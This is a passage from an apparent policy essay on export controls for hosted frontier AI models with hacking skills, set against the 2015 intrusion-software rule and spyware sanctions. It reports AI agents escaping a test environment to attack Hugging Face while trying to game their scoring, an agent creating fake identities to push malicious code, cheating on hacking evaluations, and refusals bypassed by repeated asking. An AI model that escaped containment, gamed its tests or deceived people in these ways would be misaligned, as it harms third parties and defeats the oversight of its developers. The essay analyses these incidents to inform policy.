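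There are no reports that anyone applied the June order this way, and the 2017 exemption might protect an email to the manufacturer. Still, that reading would bring back much of the 2015 problem. The researcher would have to remember which parts of an explanation came from the model, and might decide it was safer not to send it.

### The supplier can refuse and withdraw

The 2015 draft rule would have made thousands of researchers and companies classify their own work. Some would have got it wrong, as Grant Willcox may have done with his dissertation in England. With hosted models, a few developers can make most of these classification decisions, and they have technical staff and lawyers.

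A developer that hosts its AI model can enforce its rules on how people use it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares hosted and open-weight models. A developer that keeps the weights private can detect misuse, improve its safeguards as people find ways around them, choose its users and withdraw the model. If a criminal gets Claude to write part of a ransomware program, Anthropic can close the account, study how the criminal did it and change its misuse classifier for all users. A company that had sold the criminal a program to run on their own computer could do much less.

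The two cases moved at very different speeds. German prosecutors charged FinFisher's former managers eight years after the contract with Turkey, while Anthropic switched off two models within five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. That speed is useful in an emergency, but it also means a mistaken order takes effect before anyone can challenge it.

Reddie objects that this makes private companies gatekeepers, even though their commercial interests may differ from the public's. An episode from the launch of Fable 5 supports the objection. Anthropic normally told users when the model passed a blocked request to the weaker Opus 4.8. But the Stimson Center reported that Anthropic at first did not tell users suspected of distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. AI researchers objected, and two days after the launch Anthropic apologised and made the switch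 visible.

If BIS had refused a company a licence, the company would at least have known. A developer can give a user a worse answer without telling them, and the user may conclude that the model is bad at the task. Anthropic corrected this case quickly because outsiders learned of it, but they might not learn of the next one.

Releasing a model's weights permanently ends the supplier's control over it, and users can strip out any safeguards. In AISI's tests, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the hosted ones on hacking, so control through the supplier may delay the spread of a particular skill by only about that long.

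According to Reddie, open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. The restrictions therefore fall most heavily on the models that are easiest to supervise. The 2015 draft similarly exempted published tools such as Metasploit but not a company's private research. A developer could in principle escape the restrictions by publishing its model's weights, which would be the worst outcome for security. The leading American companies are unlikely to do this with their best models, because they earn money by selling access. While a model stays hosted, its supplier can control it, which strengthens the case for some restriction.

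### Limiting one skill

In 2015, BIS wanted companies to explain how their products ruled out zero-day functions, which makers of penetration-testing suites could hardly do. The developer of a hosted model can come closer to ruling them out, because it can block requests for new exploits and leave the rest of the model available.

Astra is the most important example. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released on 3 September, described it as the company's first broadly available model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra to the public, but at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. The company planned to extend this access through Daybreak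 Blue.

This separation is imperfect. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but about one request in twelve still succeeded. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried eight times would succeed at least once about half the time.

Real attackers probably face worse odds than that, because OpenAI also runs separate classifiers, watches for misuse across conversations and makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky. But the company chose the tests, and an attacker may think of a jailbreak that nobody included.

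The safeguards also affect people who have nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI warned that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks that don't appear related to security. If the system pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a program that uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface stops. Because the filters make mistakes, some legitimate work is still lost, but much less than in a shutdown.

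Being able to limit one skill in a model strengthens the case for restricting that skill and weakens the case for withdrawing the whole model. The June order hardly reflected this, since it restricted Fable 5 for longer than Mythos 5.

### What models can do alone

In the Bahraini case, an official using the console had to choose the targets, send the emails and read what came back. AI models can now carry out much of an intrusion themselves. In April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI tested how much of an intrusion the model could carry out, and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

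Some of the tests were "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved expert-level tasks 73 per cent of the time. No model could complete any task at this level before April 2025.

These tasks test separate skills, so AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that this would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview couldn't finish "Cooling Tower", a second network that includes industrial equipment.

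AISI soon received a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be luck. The "Cooling Tower" result is better evidence of progress, because no model had finished that network before.

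OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Sceptics in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) similarly argued that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on a range of hacking tests. They were right that Mythos was less exceptional than Anthropic's announcement suggested, but it is still a cause for concern that two companies had models that could take over a simulated network.

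AISI also measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long each task would take a human expert. It estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, under a fixed limit on how much text the model may process. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which amounts to almost a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

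These estimates are rough because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had timed few people on them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests are now too easy to measure it properly. A larger budget would also raise the scores, as on CyberGym.

Later models are stronger still. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

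None of this proves that a model could break into a well-run bank. AISI's networks had no defenders watching them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks. In July, AISI also reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so some scores may overstate the models' skill. OpenAI's experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. These were harder targets than AISI's networks, but the test still didn't involve an organisation whose staff could respond.

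Autonomy matters because human labour used to limit attacks. Withers noted that sophisticated operations took months of planning and thousands of hours of work, and that this may help explain why cyberattacks played a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If models do the work, a government or criminal group could attack many more targets at once.

Withers also feared that running the best models would become too expensive for defenders, who have to check everything they own, while an attacker needs to find only one weakness. AISI's figures make this less worrying for now. One run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so a company with 1,000 networks of that size could test each once for about $85,000. A large company can afford that, but it would still have to fix the weaknesses the tests found.

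### When no customer is involved

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone ordering the attack. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment when agents running on those models got out and reached the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. During the tests, the models ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

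Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied what the agents did from 7 to 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their test. They were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so they could make it accept answers they had got by cheating.

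OpenAI didn't know for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. One of the best arguments for control through developers is that they can watch what their models do, but this depends on how good their monitoring is. OpenAI has since improved its monitoring and says its safeguards for public products would have prevented the attack.

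AISI had a similar but smaller failure later that month. It had deliberately given AI models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to test what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its tests had encouraged some of this behaviour, partly because mistakes in the setup made it look to the agent as if there was no permitted solution.

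Neither incident involved a customer or an export, so a licence requirement for foreign users would not have prevented either one. The 2015 draft has nothing comparable, because a penetration-testing suite doesn't attack somebody else without an operator's instruction. AISI warned that harm can come from agents used in internal research or given privileged access, as well as from misuse of public models. The warning is also relevant to tiered access, since vetted users receive models with fewer safeguards.

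Better training may reduce the danger, but the evidence conflicts. OpenAI built a test based on the hardest tasks from the July evaluation, with tempting but forbidden targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Yet AISI reported in September that, in simulations, Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be true because the tests were different, but this means that good behaviour in one kind of test is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

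*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) responded to the Hugging Face attack by arguing that developers should have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. This makes sense, but OpenAI could already stop its tests in July and didn't know it needed to. The incidents strengthen the case for controls on how developers test and monitor models more than the case for controls on selling them abroad.

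### Do larger stakes justify more mistakes?

A government might knowingly impose an overly broad restriction on AI models because the possible damage is so large. Hoefer writes that officials can either ask whether a model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere (an incremental-risk approach) or restrict any model with a dangerous skill, even if other models have it too (a capability-based approach).

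Hoefer thinks critics underestimate the capability-based approach, because a government can't take back a skill once it has spread. If officials wait for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous, they may act too late. He also notes that the capability-based approach is easier to administer, since showing that a model is uniquely dangerous requires officials to know what every competing model can do. Governments may therefore come to prefer the broader capability-based approach even when it isn't the better one.

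Part of the argument is sound, because larger stakes do justify more false alarms. Suppose that restricting a model for a month would cost its users $100 million and might prevent an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. The restriction is worth imposing if it reduces the chance of the attack by more than one percentage point. If the attack would do $100 billion of damage, the threshold falls to a tenth of a percentage point.

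However large the stakes, a restriction does little to reduce the chance of an attack if attackers have an equally good substitute. If it also stops defenders from repairing flaws, it could make an attack more likely, and larger stakes would make that mistake worse. Even a very cautious government would therefore find it hard to avoid asking how much the restricted technology adds to the existing risk.

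The argument from irreversibility is strongest for open weights, because nobody can recall them. Hosted access is easier to reverse, so officials can usually take a few days to check the evidence before they shut a model down. Even after a shutdown, an attacker keeps any exploit the model has already written, and a competitor may have trained its own model on the hosted model's answers, as Just Security reported that Chinese companies had done.

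The Stimson Center rejects the emphasis on access. It argues that weak infrastructure and slow patching make AI-assisted attacks dangerous, so governments should put resilience ahead of limits on models. On this view, a model that finds bugs mostly endangers organisations that don't fix them. The center also noted that the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

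There are good reasons to support this. Repairing a flaw protects against every attacker, whichever model they use, while a restriction affects only some attackers for a limited time. AISI's advice to organisations is also mostly about security basics, such as installing updates and controlling access. The cut that the Stimson Center criticises would be a poor choice for a government worried about AI hacking.

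The argument is less convincing as a reason to leave models unrestricted. Organisations have often taken weeks or months to install an available patch, while Just Security says that a model may be able to exploit a new flaw within minutes or hours. Attackers can also exploit people's trust, which a software update can't fix. The agent in AISI's test, for example, tried to deceive a maintainer. The Stimson Center fears that restrictions will take money and attention away from resilience. That may be true of political attention, but Anthropic pays for its own classifiers, and Congress could fund the cybersecurity agency with or without them. The Stimson Center itself accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

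Larger stakes therefore justify acting on less certain evidence than in 2015, provided that the restriction deprives attackers of something useful and still lets defenders work. The table lists the differences and how each affects the case for control.

| Difference | Draft rule of 2015 | Hosted frontier model | Effect on the case for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Products built for intrusions | General-purpose, with hacking as one skill | Weakens it for control lists based on design |
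| Collateral loss | Mostly security work | Also coding, science and office work | Weakens it for restrictions on a whole model |
| Object controlled | Tools and researchers' knowledge | Access to a service | Strengthens it, unless answers count as exports |
| Supplier | Thousands of exporters classify their own work | A few developers can monitor, refuse and withdraw | Strengthens it until comparable open weights appear |
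| Adjustability | Licence needed for the whole product | Developer can limit one skill, imperfectly | Strengthens it for limits on that skill, weakens it for shutdowns |
| Scale and autonomy | People direct each attack | Agents can carry out many steps alone | Strengthens it, especially for developers' own tests |

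## What would a restriction that had learned from 2015 look like?

Anyone who knew how security teams work could have spotted most of the problems in the 2015 draft by reading it, and many did because BIS had asked them to. Nobody outside the government got that chance with the letter of June 2026. The mistakes in the two texts suggest seven tests for a new restriction on AI models, and officials could apply most of them within days. Each test has drawbacks, and a government in a hurry may decide to skip one, but it should understand what it would lose by doing so.

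### Before the text takes effect

Officials should be able to state who they fear, what those people would do with the model, and who would be harmed. In 2015 BIS feared spyware vendors but defined its controls by what software does. In 2026 different officials gave different reasons for restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so nobody could say what would end the restriction. A plain statement such as "we fear that ransomware gangs will use this bypass to get exploits they can't get elsewhere" would have helped, because it would have made clear that taking Mythos 5 away from vetted partners does nothing to stop those gangs.

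Naming an actor can expose intelligence or start a diplomatic quarrel. A classified annex can protect the intelligence, but it doesn't prevent the quarrel. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of US agencies approved trade restrictions on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms, but the Trump administration held the restrictions back to avoid friction with Beijing.

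Next, officials should try the draft on a list of ordinary defensive tasks. A dozen would do, including these:

- sending an exploit and its explanation to a foreign manufacturer
- running captured malware in a sandbox
- testing a foreign subsidiary's devices
- asking a model to interpret a log full of attack commands
- letting a colleague on a work visa help with any of these

Several lawyers and engineers should separately work out which tasks the draft restricts. The wording is unclear if they disagree, and too broad if they agree that a task needs a licence when nobody intended that. In 2015, British and American officials would have disagreed about whether the explanation to the manufacturer needed a licence. In 2026, asking the visa question would have shown that Anthropic's foreign engineers couldn't work on the repair the government wanted. The exercise takes a few days and requires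 outsiders who can keep a secret. These outsiders may have a commercial interest in a lax rule, so the group should include people who investigate attacks.

The first version of a restriction should include exemptions for disclosing flaws and responding to incidents. The Wassenaar members took four years to add theirs. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14093* (2023), which restricts federal agencies' use of commercial spyware, had exemptions from the start for testing, research, cybersecurity and the development of countermeasures. An agency that buys spyware for one of these purposes has 45 days to tell the president's national security adviser, so it can begin urgent work before reporting it. Some people will abuse any exemption, and a developer can't tell a defender from somebody pretending to be one without evidence, so an AI rule would also need a way for people to show that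 they qualify.

Officials should also publish the standard and apply it to every comparable model. In June, defenders and attackers could still use GPT-5.5, which Anthropic considered able to do the same work. Comparing models takes staff, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has about 30 people and has received about $30 million in total since 2024 (Rasser, 2026). *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the source of those figures, cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost $84 million a year. Equal treatment can also make a restriction wider, since an official who finds the same skill in five models may restrict all five and leave defenders without a substitute.

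### How strict, for how long and with whom

The government should start with the mildest remedy likely to work, which neither BIS's draft nor Lutnick's letter did. Milder options in June included setting a deadline for a better classifier, monitoring use more closely, and sending more coding requests to an older model. A mild remedy may fail and give attackers several more days, but officials can reduce that risk by deciding in advance what evidence would justify a stricter one.

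A restriction also needs a date for review or expiry. Lutnick's letter was to last "until further notice", and the 2013 definition of intrusion software is still in force. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation has a review date, and in June 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced that it had begun the required evaluation. But a review may change nothing. An expiry date is stronger because the restriction ends unless somebody justifies renewing it. Under Biden's spyware order, for example, a waiver lasts at most a year. A few weeks would be more suitable for an emergency order against an AI model. The drawback is that a useful rule can lapse because officials are busy or can't agree.

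Finally, other countries have to take part, or users and vendors will go where the rule is weaker. But waiting for consensus in groups like Wassenaar can delay controls. In 2024 the European Commission proposed adding items to the EU's own list because "delays in decision making" had kept the international groups from controlling them. Acting alone can also disrupt allies' work. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* noted that allied governments were already using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems when they lost access to it. A week earlier, Trump had insisted in a memorandum that no company should be able to cut off an AI system that American forces depend on.

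Rasser suggests that allies first recognise one another's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and align their export controls last. An existing network of ten governments that work on AI measurement could begin this process. It would still take longer than an emergency allows, so a first order would probably have to be national and short.

### Four instruments against the seven tests

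The table applies the tests to Lutnick's original letter, the voluntary review under the June order, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and developers' own tiered access. The bill could still change, and its regulator would decide many of the details.

| Test | June 2026 letter | Voluntary review | MONITOR Act | Tiered access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the harm and actors | Barely, mentions foreign military intelligence | Harm only, in general terms | Left largely to regulator | Lists harmful tasks, vets users |
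| Tried on defensive tasks | No | No public trial | Still possible | Partly, developers sort tasks by risk |
| Exempts disclosure and response | No | Little need, it restricts no users | None known | Yes, for approved users |
| Public standard, comparable models | No, two named models | No, secret threshold | Could do both | Some public rules, different for each developer |
| Mildest sufficient remedy | No | Yes | Unclear, can block a release | Mostly, limits tasks and users |
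| Expiry or review date | No | Each review lasts up to 30 days | None known | No fixed date, frequent revision |
| Other countries take part | No, excludes allies | None known | None known | Some foreign partners |

Even allowing for an emergency, the letter falls well short of the lessons of 2015. Lutnick could have added an expiry date in one sentence. He could also have let Mythos 5's known partners keep using it while officials investigated the partner they suspected. An exemption for defenders would have been harder to apply to Fable 5, because Anthropic didn't know who was using it.

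The voluntary review is mild enough because developers can decline it, but that also means it can't stop a developer who refuses to cooperate.

Tiered access does best, but it is a company policy, so a developer can change it without notice and a rejected applicant can't appeal to a court or regulator. A release-approval law could provide public standards and an appeals process, but only if Congress includes them. The law should also let the regulator approve a model for some users without approving it for everyone.

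### A hospital's contractor

Suppose a small hospital in Ohio controls its infusion pumps with a program whose maker has gone out of business. Its security contractor, a nine-person firm, learns of a flaw in the program. Two of the firm's engineers are Indian citizens on work visas, and another is a Canadian who works from Toronto. The firm wants an AI model to help it write an input that triggers the flaw, find out whether an attacker could use the flaw to change a dose, write a patch, and run the input again to test the patch.

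Under the June letter, supplying either model to the three foreign engineers required a licence, but all nine lost access when Anthropic shut the models down. Two weeks later, Lutnick allowed listed organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. A firm this small would probably not have been on the list. Listing the hospital would not have covered the contractor's engineers, because they are not the hospital's employees.

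The firm's loss would have been modest, though. It probably never had Mythos 5, and Fable 5 already blocked exploit writing. For a simple flaw, the engineers could have used GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model. Those models might not have been enough for a difficult flaw, but the letter would only have worsened a problem the firm already had.

The voluntary review wouldn't restrict the contractor, though it might delay a new model by up to 30 days. The June order also includes a promise to help rural hospitals get covered models. Under the MONITOR Act, the contractor can use the model on the developer's terms if the regulator approves it. If the regulator refuses, the hospital loses the model along with everyone else, unless the regulator can make exceptions.

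With tiered access, the contractor could apply to Anthropic's Defense tier, which covers checking flaws, and expect an answer in a few days. That tier might be enough to trigger the flaw and write the patch. Proving that an attacker could change a dose might require the Red Team tier, where approval takes a few weeks. The hospital could disconnect the server in the meantime, but then nurses would have to set the pumps by hand.

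A rule that passed all seven tests could do better. The hospital would confirm in writing that the firm may test this program. The developer would check the confirmation with the hospital and open access the same day to named engineers of any nationality, except any with ties to an actor the government had named. The developer would keep the logs for later inspection. A criminal might forge the hospital's letter, so the developer should phone the hospital on a number it found independently.

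### Rasser's graduated remedies

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, proposes an agency, created by law, that would review frontier models for 30 days before release, with outside experts checking the results. If someone later reported an urgent danger, the agency would have 72 hours to test the claim and could then impose a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency issued a written decision within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, and developers could go to court.

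The remedy would depend on the finding. The last column of the table adds what each remedy might mean for the hospital's contractor.

| Finding | Rasser's remedy | Likely effect on the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | Patch and monitoring | Keeps the model, perhaps with more mistaken blocks |
| Moderate help to attackers | Conditions on release, narrower access, more logging | Keeps it after a check |
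| High-risk skill with safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required repairs | Keeps it only if approved |
| Acute threat to national security | Emergency order, classified review, escalation to other agencies | May lose it for a time |

The White House heard of Amazon's finding on Thursday 11 June, so a 72-hour review would have finished on Sunday. There would have been an independent test that first weekend and, if the test supported Anthropic, a patch instead of a shutdown. The June dispute wouldn't necessarily have ended sooner, because the written decision might not have come until mid-July, two weeks after Lutnick lifted the actual restriction.

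The parties would still have argued about which category Amazon's finding belonged in. Rasser thinks 72 hours would be enough because the agency would have tested the model before release and would only need to check the new claim. The emergency procedure therefore depends on the mandatory 30-day review, which is the most burdensome part of the plan. Rasser expects the review to run largely alongside tests that developers do anyway. A known delay is also easier for customers to plan for than a sudden shutdown. One customer, Legion LegalTech, told a court that losing access was eroding its viability.

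Rasser anticipates that companies or politicians might capture the agency, so the plan includes fixed, staggered terms for its leaders, published findings, several competing evaluators and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. These protections seem sensible, though a president who dislikes a company could still pressure the agency's leaders. Rasser's better argument is that in June one company's private report to senior officials led to the restriction of another company's product, with no public record.

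### Restricting buyers and sellers instead of tools

Governments have also tried to limit spyware by targeting the companies that sell it and the people who abuse it. These measures mostly avoid the problem of defining an exploit in law, and they usually don't affect defenders.

In November 2021 the United States put the Israeli spyware makers NSO Group and Candiru on its Entity List, which restricts what others may sell to a named company. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), the two had supplied spyware that foreign governments used against journalists, activists and officials. Anyone wanting to send them American goods, software or technology covered by the export rules needed a licence, which the bureau would refuse by default. A committee of several departments made the decision, whereas Lutnick's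 letter did not go through that step. The listing restricted penetration testers only if they wanted to supply the listed companies.

The listing seems to have hurt NSO. Gizmodo reported in 2023 that the company had "visibly struggled" since the listing and suffered a series of financial debacles, though lawsuits and scandal probably contributed. NSO has also worked hard to get off the list. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that it spent at least $7.6 million on American lobbying from 2020 to 2024, some of it before the listing. In late 2025 NSO appointed David Friedman, once President Trump's bankruptcy lawyer, as chairman and said that American investors had bought the company. American ownership could make the listing redundant, because the list covers only foreign companies.

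There is less evidence that the listing reduced spying. Dark Reading's *Commercial Spyware Use Roars Back Despite Sanctions* found that vendors seemed to have become better at hiding. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in April 2026 that about 100 countries had access to spyware and similar tools, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026), but nobody knows how many would have had access without the listing. A list can also include only companies that officials know about, and the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024) found that the public knew much about only a handful of vendors.

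Biden's 2023 order uses the government's power as a customer by barring federal agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that threatens US security or that foreign governments are likely to misuse. The order defines spyware partly by access to a computer "without the consent of the user, administrator, or owner". This definition is clearer than the 2013 definition of intrusion software, which ignored consent.

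The order had some effect at first. In 2024 the Biden administration paused a $2 million contract between Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the spyware company Paragon to check whether it complied. The Trump administration revived the contract in August 2025, after an American private equity firm bought Paragon. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation called this an "end run" around the order. American ownership removed the objection that a foreign government or person controlled the company. But the order also covers spyware that foreign governments have used to intimidate journalists or activists, and researchers had found Paragon's product on the phones of journalists and activists in Italy. ICE's acting director said its use of spyware complied with the order. The contract had ended by January 2026, and it is unclear whether ICE ever used Paragon's product.

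Measures against named people are also easy to reverse. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, which makes the Predator spyware. An official said they had shown they were separating themselves from the group, according to Newsmax's *Trump Administration Removes Spyware-linked Execs From Sanctions List* (2025). Two months later a Greek court convicted one of the three. A government should be able to lift sanctions on people who have changed their ways, but it ought to publish the evidence.

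The EU's 2021 rule is based on how the buyer will use a product. An exporter may need a licence for a surveillance product that is on no control list if the product may be intended for repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that discovers such a use through its own checks must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. The rule can cover a new product before negotiators agree on a definition, but it gives a careless exporter a reason not to check thoroughly. The European Commission was required to publish guidelines on these checks but did not do so until October 2024.

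The rule's effect is hard to measure because the Commission's headline figures do not separate unlisted products from listed ones. In 2024 EU governments received 320 applications to export surveillance products. Of these, 233 were for telephone and internet interception systems (Mulassano, 2026, *Dual-use goods*).

The rule would also need new wording for AI. Respectus' *EU* quotes the rule's definition of surveillance products as items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". Claude isn't designed for that, and someone who uses a model to sabotage a power station isn't conducting surveillance. A rule for AI could still consider how the buyer intends to use the product, but no longer ask whether it was specially designed for surveillance.

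Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on standards for spyware, hackers for hire and the trade in vulnerabilities. Its code for governments is voluntary and has no penalty for those that break their promises. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that 27 countries had signed the code by July 2026, but Israel and India, where many vendors are based, were not taking part. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN human rights expert, fears that the process makes spyware seem normal.

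Guidelines for companies followed in November 2026, with American support. They recommend checking customers, complying with export controls and monitoring who can use a product. Starks (2026) reported in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that human rights groups had wanted mandatory kill switches and more transparency. It is too early to judge the guidelines, and governments still have no common way to report what they have done about either text. The Pall Mall Process may be more useful as a place for governments to exchange information, and AI was one of the main subjects of its November meeting.

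These measures threatened little defensive work compared with the 2015 draft, and the Entity List put real pressure on at least one vendor. But they depend on governments that often want spyware themselves. They also do nothing about an AI agent that attacks someone without a customer's instructions.

### Checking who owns the customer

The Atlantic Council proposes applying what it learned about spyware vendors to the customers of AI companies. It cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of China's Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but the export rules don't stop their subsidiaries from using American AI models.

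The proposal would require resellers and business customers to disclose their real owners. Officials would also track the executives and owners of restricted companies, because people from a spyware firm that gets into trouble often reappear at a new one. The think tank also wants to screen American investment in offensive AI abroad and to involve allied countries.

Ownership checks would answer part of the concern about Chinese access in June without cutting off every foreigner. The hospital's contractor would fill in a form about its owners, and its Indian engineers could keep working. The checks would be less effective against fake customers. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and people who open accounts under false names won't disclose their real owners. Developers would also have to verify identities and watch for suspicious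 use. Tracking individuals could be unfair to an engineer who left a spyware company to work in defence, so the rules should include a way to get off the list.

### Objections from both sides

People who want stricter controls can object that attackers will exploit every exemption. *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe* (Jones, 2026) reports that researchers have seen growing use of Artex, an AI tool for penetration testing, in spying operations. If a law let penetration testers use unrestricted models, some spies would pose as testers.

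Some exemptions carry more risk than others. An exemption for reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it gives an attacker almost nothing. One for analysing malware carries somewhat more risk, and one for building new exploits carries the most. Reporting should therefore need no permission. Incident responders could start work at once and notify somebody afterwards, as American agencies do under the spyware order. People who want help building exploits should have to prove who they are and who hired them.

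There is a strong case that a two-month comment period is too slow, because models' hacking skills are improving so fast that a rule that took a year to write would address models several generations old. But officials can prepare the list of defensive tasks and recruit trusted reviewers before an emergency, then issue a temporary order and consult while it is in force. If a bypass is spreading by the hour, even 72 hours may be too long, and a temporary shutdown on weak evidence could be right. The expiry date matters most in that case, because officials know least when they sign.

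Critics object that even a well-drafted restriction on a tool would do more harm than good. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, so it expects a freely available equivalent of Mythos within a year. According to CEPA, misapplied export controls encourage foreign competitors, and European and Asian customers were already looking for less erratic suppliers after June. Withers recommends, among other measures, clarifying when developers are liable for cyber harm from their models. Liability would give developers a reason to be careful without requiring officials to decide which tools are offensive.

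These critics are right about most long-term controls on general-purpose models. Once free substitutes catch up with the best model, a licence requirement burdens defenders and stops few attackers. The objection is weaker against a short restriction on a hosted model that has a skill attackers can't yet get elsewhere, if defenders keep access. Liability also works slowly, since courts usually award damages after an attack, and a developer may not be able to pay for the harm from a very large attack.
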